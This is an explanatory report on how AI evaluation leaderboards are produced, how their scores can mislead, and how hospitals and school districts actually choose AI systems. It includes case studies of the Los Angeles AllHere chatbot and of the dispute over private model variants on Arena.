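# Accountability for AI evaluation rankings in healthcare and education: what an auditable evaluation would require

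## What an AI ranking is and how one is produced

A leaderboard is a public table that orders AI systems by score or by users' votes. Most leaderboards are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each question or task is called an item. Anyone can read these tables for free, including people who have to choose an AI system for a hospital or a school district. Those people have a much harder time finding out how a given number was produced, or who would be accountable if it were wrong.

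Suppose a hospital wants a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to turn doctors' dictated notes into structured visit records. Its purchasing committee consults the *Healthcare & Medical Index*, a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of other firms' models. Artificial Analysis gives note drafting as an example of work the index is relevant to. Claude Opus 5.5 holds the top two places, with 58 and 56 points, at two settings that differ in how much it reasons before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is third with 54. The committee doesn't yet know what the points were awarded for or whether a two-point difference matters.

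### The publishing rule and the average

The evaluation pipeline is everything between a model and its published rank: test items, exclusions, prompts, settings, scorer, statistics and publication rules. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* describes a rank as the final result of a calculation. The calculation is easiest to follow by starting with the rank and working backwards.

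A ranking depends on a rule about which results to include. The research group Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks, keeps the highest score a model has reached on each one across settings and hosting companies, to capture the upper end of the model's ability. Epoch AI discloses this rule, so readers can allow for it. They can't do so when a developer privately tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result. Because scores vary from run to run, the best of several results will tend to overstate a model's ability even if all the versions are equally good. Critics have raised this problem about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

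The health index is a weighted average of six sub-scores: medical knowledge (25%), multi-step office work (25%), reasoning over long patient records (15%), use of business software (15%), avoidance of invented answers (10%) and general reasoning (10%). According to Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the office-work score comes from a test named AA-Briefcase, and the same version of that test also feeds the company's indexes for law, finance, engineering, economics and business operations. The office-work and business-software tests together make up 40% of the "healthcare" score, although the work they cover is mostly not medical. There is a reasonable case for this weighting, since hospital staff do a lot of office work and the company derives its weights from how often each capability appears in a standard catalogue of work tasks, but it means that a committee would be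 wrong to read a score of 58 as a medical grade.

The choice of weights can decide who wins. Take two invented models and two sub-tests:

| | Medical knowledge | Office tasks | Average, weighted 60/40 | Average, weighted 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Model B | 70 | 72 | 70.8 | 71.0 |

Model A leads under the first set of weights and Model B under the second, although neither model's answers changed. Operators of real rankings also change their weights. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis health index gave medical knowledge 30% and business software 10%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61 on that version, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and 58 on the later one. Because some of the tests changed along with the weights, the two scores alone don't show how much of the drop came from each.

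An average can also hide large differences between the scores it combines. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* breaks down the company's general-purpose ranking and shows that Mistral Large 4's total of 26.0 includes 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. A buyer who needs a model for only one of these should use that score instead of the total.

### Three ways of scoring an answer

The scorer, which determines whether an answer is good, can be an answer key, a program, a human rater or another AI model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching against a key for at least part of the score. Language models did some of the scoring in 17.1%, and human raters did some in 13.0%. The review only covers work up to 2024, and the use of AI scorers has probably grown since.

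**An answer key** works like a school exam.

- Item: A pupil writes 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/8. Did the pupil (A) add the denominators or (B) multiply the numerators?
- Score: The key holds A, so A earns one point and any other reply earns none.

Using a program to score a model's replies against an answer key is inexpensive and repeatable. It fails when the key is wrong or when the program rejects a correct answer because of its format. It only suits questions with one right answer.

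**Human preference** asks which of two answers a person likes better.

- Item: A doctor asks how to explain a new blood-pressure drug to a patient, and two unnamed models reply.
- Score: The doctor picks the reply on the left, which counts as a win for that model and a loss for the other.

Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025) describes a leaderboard of this kind that only clinicians can use. A rating formula then turns wins and losses into ranks. On the conventional Elo scale, borrowed from chess, model A's chance of beating model B is $1/(1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400})$, where $R$ is a model's rating, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* reports that four rating methods produced different rankings from the same votes, and that the Elo results depended heavily on settings the operator picks.

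Votes are also slow to gather. *MedArena* (2026) reports that the platform had 1,571 preferences across 12 models by November 2025, or about 24 for each of the 66 possible pairs if they are evenly spread. And a vote doesn't record why the clinician preferred an answer. Stanford HAI found that bold text and lists significantly influenced which answer won.

**An LLM judge** is a language model that scores answers, usually against a rubric that lists things a good answer should or shouldn't contain.

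- Item: A parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby with a fever.
- Score: "Says a doctor must see the baby today" (+8, met); "asks how the parent took the temperature" (+4, not met); "recommends ibuprofen" (−6, met). The total is 2 of a possible 12 points, or 17%.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, works this way, using criteria written by physicians. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the judge marks it as met or not met, so a single conversation can score below zero. The final score is the mean over all conversations, limited to between 0 and 100%, and each conversation counts equally however many criteria it has.

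Researchers can check whether the judge marks as a physician would, because HealthBench comes with 29,511 model responses that physicians have already graded. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used a sample of 3,000 of them to compare the judge GPT-4.1 with physicians, and had GPT-4.1 mark Google's AI-written search summaries against 41,180 criteria. The main attraction of the method is that no hospital could pay doctors to make that many judgements for one purchase. The drawback is that the judge is itself a product that changes. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August 2026, scores on its general index rose slightly, although the order of the models stayed largely the same.

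### Prompts, items and the model itself

Evaluators differ in how they put questions to a model before scoring its answers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four software packages that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The packages used different instructions and three different default values of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature, one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few questions.

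Other settings have larger effects. For tasks that take many steps, a model runs inside a scaffold, software that supplies its tools and instructions. Changing only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on a coding benchmark by up to 11% and another model's by up to 15%. The company that hosts the model also affects its score. In one of Epoch AI's tests, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the host correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. The same error could mislead readers of a table that ranks one model twice, at different reasoning settings.

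Readers can easily miss that an evaluator has left out part of a test. OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in that coding benchmark because of trouble with its infrastructure, which left out 4.6% of the test. Leaving items out may be acceptable, but readers need to know which ones are missing and why. They also need to know whether the evaluator retried failed connections, dropped them or counted them as wrong answers.

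The items come above the exclusions, and the main danger there is contamination, which is a model's exposure to benchmark items or answers during its training. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. The usual remedy is a sequestered test, whose items the operator keeps from developers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme of this sort in 2026 and lists quantum science, genomics and public safety as its first subjects. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* marks as private the tests that supply at least 75% of the health index. That protects the score from contamination, but it also means the hospital can't read most of the questions.

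The pipeline starts with the model, but one model name can cover several releases, compressed copies and system prompts (standing instructions that the user doesn't see). A hospital may also be buying a finished product that contains a model, in which case the product may have little in common with the ranked model beyond the name.

### Constructs, confidence intervals and ties

Even an error-free pipeline yields only a score, which is distinct from the construct, the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. "Clinical reasoning" is a construct, and so is "good feedback on an essay". A benchmark has construct validity to the extent that its score is evidence about the construct. One check is whether scores on two tests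 of medical skill correlate more closely with each other than either does with scores on a history quiz. If they don't, the two tests may both be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

A confidence interval is a range around a score that shows how precise the score is, meaning how far it might move with another sample of similar questions. The method for computing a 95% interval gives a range that contains the true value for about 95 of every 100 samples. If a model answers 77% of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23/198}$, or about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 71% to 83%.

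Two systems are in a statistical tie when the gap between them is too small for the test to distinguish from chance. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, works out how many questions a given gap requires. When both models answer the same questions, the number needed is

$$N^* = \frac{2.80^2 \times \sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the gap and $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the question-by-question difference between the models. The 2.80 reflects a conventional standard: a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. Say one model scores 78.3% and another 77.5%, and on one question in ten exactly one of them is right. Then $\sigma_D^2$ is about 0.1, and separating the two takes about 12,250 questions. Few benchmarks are that long.

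Kotawala applied the test to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark with 12,032 questions, and 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs fell short. The count rose to 6 after allowing for similarities between questions in the same subject. For these pairs, the benchmark is too small to support the order in the table. This doesn't prove that the models are equal, and the standard is stricter than ordinary statistical significance. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about rankings of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks.

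It also matters which kind of accuracy the interval describes. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the exact items in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ clearly on the first but not on the second. A hospital cares about the second, because its patients' questions won't be the ones in the benchmark.

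Operators could show all this. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives every model a 95% interval and reports how many models are statistically indistinguishable from the leader. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The health index lists its leaders at 58, 56 and 54 without intervals, and a quarter of each total comes from 91 office tasks that each model attempts once. The committee can't tell from the list whether the two-point lead is real.

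### Who answers for a ranking

Several parties produce, use or are affected by a ranking. The developer builds the model and may choose which version to submit. A benchmark author writes the items and the answer key or rubric, and a leaderboard operator runs the tests or collects the votes, sets the weights and publishes the table. These roles can overlap. OpenAI, for example, develops models and also wrote HealthBench. The buyer is the hospital or school district. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) lists procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports, although the document is written mainly for technical staff. The end user is the doctor or teacher who works with the product, and the patient or pupil is affected by its errors.

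Some of these parties can disclose or learn more about a system than its ranking shows. A developer can publish a model card, a structured public description of the system's purpose, data, tested performance and limits. A buyer can carry out local validation by testing the system on its own cases and users before or after purchase. Local validation is the most direct way to find the deployment gap, the difference between a system's published score and its results in real use. Patients and pupils can neither publish a model card nor test the system, and they had no say in choosing it.

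*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European government, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a professional body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition suits rankings well and is narrower than common usage, which applies the word to almost anything good in public life. For a leaderboard, it sets three conditions: someone must explain the result, someone must be able to check it, and an error must have consequences for someone.

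Transparency alone doesn't meet them. Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, scoring methods and version history, but this doesn't oblige anyone to answer a hospital's questions about them. The party that checks a leaderboard doesn't need the power to punish, though. Bovens points out that ombudsmen and audit offices usually can't enforce their findings and leave that to parliaments. A leaderboard's checker could likewise leave the consequences to buyers, who can cancel a contract, or to a court.

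Checking is the step that depends most on records. An audit is an independent check of a stated claim against stated criteria, with access to the evidence behind it. That evidence is the evaluation record, the preserved files and decisions from which a published score can be reconstructed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to keep every input and output, the judge's logs, the model version, the host and all the settings. Without these details, differences between scores can be hard to explain. Epoch AI ran one model 16 times on a benchmark and got a mean score of 0.55, give or take 0.03, which differed from other reported results. It suspected the settings but could not identify the cause, because the people who run benchmarks often don't report which prompt and temperature they used.

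## How clinicians, hospitals and school districts choose AI systems

An error in a ranking does little harm if nobody uses the ranking to choose a system. Rankings could influence three kinds of choice. A doctor or teacher may pick a free tool without asking anyone's permission. A hospital or school district may buy a product, usually after a review. The company that sells the product chooses the language model inside it, often without telling the buyer which one. Surveys and interviews from 2025 and 2026 give a rough picture of how people make these choices, and leaderboards barely appear in it. This is only weak evidence that leaderboards don't matter, because a survey that doesn't offer them as an answer will tend to miss their influence.

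### Clinicians and teachers who pick a free tool

OpenEvidence, an AI search engine and chatbot for medical professionals, is free to clinicians who verify their licence, so a doctor can start using it without a purchasing committee's review. It had 1.12 million verified US clinicians as users in September 2026, including nurses and physician assistants, according to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, said they were sending more than 40 million queries in 30 days, or about 36 each if all of them were active.

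Other estimates suggest heavy use. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* says that about two-thirds of US physicians use OpenEvidence, but gives no source. It also cites a March 2026 report by Doximity, a competitor of OpenEvidence, in which 74% of physicians used AI daily, up 10 percentage points from a year earlier.

These numbers don't show why clinicians chose the tool. The perfect score that OpenEvidence advertises on a medical exam benchmark may have played a part, but the price and the speed (about five seconds per answer, according to the company) seem at least as likely to explain the growth. Darwin, the model that earned the score, is available only by application, and clinicians get a different model, Osler, by default. Most of the clinicians in the user count had also presumably signed up before the score existed, since Fierce Healthcare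 reported that count and Darwin's release in the same article.

Teachers have also taken up AI quickly. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), by an organisation that reviews teaching materials, cites a RAND survey in which the share of US teachers using AI to plan lessons rose from roughly a quarter in 2023–24 to more than half in 2024–25. Many tutoring, writing and translation tools are free, and families often buy the rest, so these tools are among the least likely to go through district review.

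Until January 2026, teachers could get independent ratings from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that had scored more than 2,800 education products on their potential for learning. It then paused those reviews to focus on the risks AI products pose to children, which leaves teachers with less help finding products that teach well.

### Hospitals that buy a product

Hospitals tend to start with companies they already buy from. According to Bain & Company's *Healthcare IT Investment*, about 6 in 10 healthcare providers look first to the vendor of their electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts, if its product is "good enough". Only about 20% mainly look for the best product in each category. KLAS Research, a firm that surveys health technology customers, found a similar pattern in 2025. It had validated more than 650 vendors, but the market leaned heavily towards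 incumbents such as Microsoft and the EHR company Epic (HIT Consultant, 2025).

A buyer who wants a system that is good enough has limited use for a ranking. A low score might rule out a weak product, but the difference between first and fourth place probably wouldn't change the decision.

Many hospitals are unwilling to wait long for their EHR vendors to build new features. Qventus' *Beyond the Pilot* (2026) draws on a survey and interviews with more than 60 technology leaders at medium and large health systems. Of these leaders, 74% called reliance on their EHR vendor an obstacle to their AI plans, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress* (2026). HIT Consultant reports that only 22% would wait 18 months for that vendor to build a feature, down from 52% in 2025. Qventus sells AI to hospitals, so it has an interest in finding that they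 are tired of waiting. But 72% of the same leaders also said they would prefer a single AI partner for many uses, which favours large suppliers over whichever product ranks first in a particular table.

In a survey of 25 health system executives, 92% said their organisations evaluate other companies' AI tools before deployment, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*. Thorough testing would be good protection against a misleading ranking, but these evaluations range from formal test cases with a business sign-off to small pilots. In *Validation and Trust* (2026), UPMC, the health system whose Center for Connected Medicine ran the survey with KLAS, acknowledged significant gaps in validation, testing environments and the measurement of success.

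The chief digital officer of Hackensack Meridian Health, a large health system, told Digital Health Insights that his organisation considers whether it needs a product, whether it already owns something that does the job, whether it can introduce the product responsibly, and whether the product will be sustainable months or years later. A benchmark could help it judge whether it can introduce a product responsibly, but has little bearing on the other criteria.

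### School districts that buy a product

School buyers rely heavily on people they know. In Tech & Learning's *The State of School Purchasing Report (2026)*, 72% named teachers and peers as a trusted way to discover products, 69% named education publications and 56% named outreach by vendors. A buyer could therefore learn of a ranking from a colleague, a magazine article or a sales presentation without ever opening the leaderboard.

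The Gates Foundation's *Buying blind* similarly lists vendor demonstrations, peer referrals, cost and brand recognition. It adds that these signals are rarely based on independent evidence about pupils' results. The document is a brief for a research project, though, so this is a premise for the project to examine rather than a finding.

There are better numbers on what districts require from vendors. CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, received responses from 607 US districts for its *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026). It asked which kinds of product information they demand:

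| Information required from vendors | Share of districts |
|---|---|
| Safety | 55% |
| Interoperability with other systems | 46% |
| Usability | 45% |
| Evidence-based design | 41% |
| Accessibility for all learners | 29% |
| None of these | 31% |

Even the 41% may overstate how many districts see test results, because a vendor could arguably show "evidence-based design" by citing general research on learning. Some purchases get little scrutiny of any kind. 24% of districts had no established process for interoperability, and one respondent complained that supervisors had bought technology without doing any research. In San Diego, school board members didn't know about an AI purchase by their own district, according to The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024).

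Some districts run trials before adopting an AI tool. *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) describes one in Sumner County, Tennessee, where middle-school reading scores had stopped improving. The district tried an AI literacy tool called Coursemojo for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, and then kept it. The other half could have served as a comparison group, but Sequeira gives no reading results for either half.

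The school district in Allentown, Pennsylvania, reviews AI products in two phases, with fixed requirements that include student safety and data security. Vendors must agree that the district owns the chat logs and promise not to train AI models on students' data. A product could meet all of these sensible conditions and still teach badly. The superintendent said that individual districts bear the whole burden of these decisions and that state guidance would help.

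### What ten education companies disclose

A district that wanted to compare products on teaching quality would struggle to do so. In September 2026, EdReports published a market scan of ten providers: four of the largest publishers, three mid-sized curriculum companies and three digital-first companies. The scan used only public information to catalogue each provider's AI products, their main features and the company's claims about them, and it didn't test any of the products.

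The companies often had evidence for their older products, but it rarely covered the AI features and often predated them. Some companies put results for the original product on the page advertising the AI version, where a reader could easily mistake them for results for the AI. Only one of the ten companies cited third-party evidence on student outcomes from its AI tool specifically.

EdReports also found no standard way to compare AI features on whether they improve learning or fit the rest of a curriculum. Most existing frameworks and certificates cover privacy, safety, bias and interoperability. Several companies pointed to their membership of responsible AI alliances, which publish principles but don't evaluate individual products. Some newer projects pair AI tools with outside researchers, including a grant programme run by Accelerate and a collaboration based at Boston University. These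 projects usually study one product at a time, so districts can't yet use them to compare products.

EdReports scanned only ten companies, chosen to represent different parts of the market, so its counts don't generalise to the whole industry. Its scan of public marketing pages also can't establish what evidence a company might provide during a sale. But those pages are what a teacher or a small district is likely to see, and the scan is convincing about what they contain.

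### The AllHere purchase in Los Angeles

In 2023 the school board of Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest district in the United States, approved a $6.2 million contract with AllHere, a small Boston company, to build a chatbot called Ed that would act as a personal assistant to pupils. Ed didn't exist yet, so no ranking could have covered it. The district said that nothing suitable was available off the shelf, and that it had run a competitive bidding process and considered three companies, according to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*. It also said it had known of no warning signs about AllHere's finances.

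It is still unclear what the district checked about AllHere's ability to do the work. In September 2024, The 74, an education news site, asked the district for the bids and for records of how it had judged the company's qualifications. Keierleber and Moore report in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (2026) that the district replied 17 months later, asking whether the site still wanted the records. They describe AllHere as having had little or no experience with AI. They also obtained a calendar invitation for a meeting between district leaders, AllHere's chief executive and a consultant close to the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, about five months before the board's vote. They couldn't confirm that the meeting took place.

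The chatbot Ed launched in March 2024. Three months later, AllHere furloughed most of its staff and the district withdrew Ed, having paid about $3 million. A district spokesperson refused to tell The Markup how Ed had performed or how many people had used it. The Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho will appoint task force after collapse of company* (2024) reported that Carvalho promised a task force that would finish in about three months. By March 2026, the task force had shared no findings. Prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors, and she pleaded not guilty. Carvalho resigned in June 2026 during an FBI investigation into the project. He denies wrongdoing and had not been charged by then, according to KLVI AM 560's *Carvalho Resigns As L.A. Schools Superintendent* (2026).

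Anyone auditing this purchase would need the bids, the district's assessment of them and the results of any pilot. The district may have done careful technical checks, but the public cannot tell without those records.

### Companies that choose the model for the buyer

Many AI products run on a language model from another company. The model affects how well the product works, so a hospital or district could in principle learn something useful about a product from a model leaderboard, but only if it knows which model the product uses. EdReports found that education companies don't always disclose this. Most of their product pages imply the AI is the company's own, though the privacy policy or technical documents sometimes reveal a licensed model. The model can also change after the sale. OpenEvidence switched its users from the previous default model to Osler without their choosing it.

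*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that software developers don't simply choose the highest-scoring model. It compares scores on Artificial Analysis' general index with usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach models from many companies. In December 2025, about 90% of usage went to models that scored roughly 60 or lower, when the best model scored above 70. Programmers used models close to the top, while translation and role-play ran mostly on much weaker ones. Usage well below the top was also common among business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

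Cost is probably a large part of the reason. In the simplest version of the analysis by Demirer and colleagues, each extra point on the index was associated with a price about 3.9% higher. A company that drafts routine letters to parents may have no reason to pay for the leading model. But these results are weak evidence about medical or education vendors, because OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young companies and nearly half of recent usage was for programming.

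### Whether a rank changes what people choose

No study appears to have measured how much a published score or rank changes what hospitals and schools buy, or what clinicians and teachers use. Even a close match between score and usage in the OpenRouter data wouldn't show that scores influenced users' choices, because better models tend to get higher scores and would attract more users anyway.

The closest direct evidence comes from interviews with eight computer science researchers, who should be unusually familiar with leaderboards. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) asked them how they choose language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Participants generally distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Eight people recruited through one university department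 and their contacts can't represent doctors or teachers, but school purchasing staff probably don't study leaderboards more closely than computer scientists do.

Rankings may affect adoption indirectly, even when buyers rely on recommendations. One colleague who reads a leaderboard may advise twenty who don't, and a vendor may pick a model by its rank and then sell a product built on it to hundreds of hospitals. This influence is unmeasured, but it could be considerable even if few buyers look at a ranking themselves.

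Measuring the effect of rankings on usage or sales would require a case where a model's rank changed while the model stayed the same. Ranking operators create such cases when they correct an error or change how they weight test scores, and a researcher could then check whether usage or sales followed the new order. The revision of Artificial Analysis' health index came close, but some of its tests changed too, so buyers who switched models afterwards might have been responding to new information about the models' abilities.

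## Private testing and scoring errors on two general leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. It opened in 2023 and became the best-known general leaderboard for language models. Since November 2025 it has published a separate ranking for prompts about medicine and healthcare, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The voter is usually the person who typed the prompt, who may not be a clinician.

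### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena first used Elo ratings and later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates every model's strength at once from the whole set of votes. Each model $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i$, and its chance of beating model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

A model of strength 3 should therefore win 75% of its votes against a model of strength 1. The software finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes, then converts them to a points scale like Elo's.

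This method can rank two models that were never compared directly, provided that comparisons with other models connect them. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula implies that A would beat C. The inference is safe only if the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance and the prompts stay broadly similar over time.

Arena also decides which votes count. In July 2025 it tightened its filters for repeated prompts, which remove around 10% of votes, and for prompts that try to make a model reveal its name, which account for less than 4%. In May 2026 it began correcting for a bias towards the answer on the left in one type of head-to-head comparison. Anyone checking a rating would need these rules as well as the votes.

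### Private variants before the Llama 4 release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known critique of Arena. It combines data on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and the project began when they noticed that Arena was showing one of those models to users less often than its competitors. They disclose this, and most of their battle data is public, but their choice of complaints is not neutral.

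The researchers scraped about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 to find unreleased models. They identified 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, all of Meta's in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. They also found 16 Meta variants on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding, bringing the company's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic labs.

Arena didn't require a provider to release every variant it tested or to make public the scores of those it dropped. A provider could therefore test many variants, withdraw most of them and publish one, which is hidden selection. Singh and colleagues call the withdrawals "retraction", though the public had never seen the scores. They had no access to those scores either, so they couldn't establish that Meta published its highest scorer or how many points it gained from the selection.

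The model that Meta did enter took second place, according to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Arena then said, in a statement reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2025)), that this was a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection and added the publicly available version to the leaderboard. For a buyer, a rank earned by a different model from the one on offer is arguably worse than an inflated score.

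### Unequal access to prompts and votes

A provider whose model appears in a battle can usually see the prompt, so more battles mean more data about what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. A single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a start-up.

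Old prompts are useful because users repeat them, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To estimate how much a provider could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, which uses an LLM to judge answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

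| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard has no human voters and isn't representative of Arena's leaderboard. This is a good reason not to translate the result into rating points. But ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, so at least some of the gain would probably carry over.

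Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. An inactive model keeps a rating based on older prompts while the mix of prompts changes. Non-English prompts, for example, rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

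### Arena's reply and its current rules

Arena rejected the charge of favouritism, replying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four private Cohere variants on the main leaderboard and describe them as part of their own experiment. A policy open to everyone could still favour the companies that know about it and can afford to build 27 variants.

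Part of the dispute is about definitions. Arena said *The Leaderboard Illusion* put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's share for open-weight models gives about 39%, so the two sides roughly agree on this figure.

In its first public response, Arena said it only publishes the score of the model a provider releases. Willison found this disappointing, because a provider can still use the private scores to choose which variant to release. That criticism seems right, since the rule only stops a provider from attaching one variant's score to another.

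The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several private variants. Arena gives each one an anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes unless the provider withdraws it, and shares the result privately with the provider. Several other rules have changed since the dispute or address the problems it raised:

- Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model had anonymous tests before release. The mark stays until enough new votes arrive.
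- A provider that wants a score listed before full public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.
- Arena keeps a public list of retired models, and it gives less weight to battles between models that appear often.

Arena typically samples public models at equal rates, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, listed extra battles for new or leading models as an example of an adjustment. The later version omits this example.

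Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every private score and setting a public limit on variants, such as three at a time. Arena has done neither. A reader who sees the "preliminary" mark learns that a model had private tests, but not whether it was one of two variants or one of 27. Arena's claim that anyone can audit the leaderboard from its released data can't apply to these tests, because Arena releases only a fraction of its data and doesn't publish the private results.

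### Why the best of 27 variants scores too high

The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain from testing 10 variants at about 100 points in one passage, and the gain from testing 20 at about 50 points in another. Both numbers come from a simulation. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the critics chose. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

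Suppose a provider tests $k$ variants that are all equally good and publishes the highest score. Each score equals the true ability plus a random error, whose typical size is the standard error, $s$. Because the variants are equally good, the highest score is the one with the most favorable error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the published score will on average be too high by $0.56s$ for $k = 2$, $1.54s$ for $k = 10$, $2.00s$ for $k = 27$ and $2.25s$ for $k = 50$.

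Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model to Arena twice without saying so. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Each score had a 95% interval of roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that error, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average.

Arena replied that the two intervals overlap and that the gap is ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a provider that picks the highest score benefits from that noise.

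With more votes, there is less noise to exploit. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. Arena's estimate of 11 is therefore believable, and 100 points is far too high for variants of equal quality. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them is genuine. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Arena thinks it is good if its votes help a provider find its best model. But the votes measure improvement in what Arena's voters like, which may not be what a hospital needs.

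Arena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If the old votes stay in the calculation, the bias shrinks gradually. For example, adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would halve the expected inflation. Calculating the public score from new votes only would be a cleaner solution. Arena can evidently do this, because in July 2026 it updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to include only votes from 1 July onwards.

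The calculation changes for a benchmark with fixed questions. All the variants face the same easy and hard items, so their errors tend to move together. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error of variant $v$ is

$$e_v = s\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,F + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_v\right)$$

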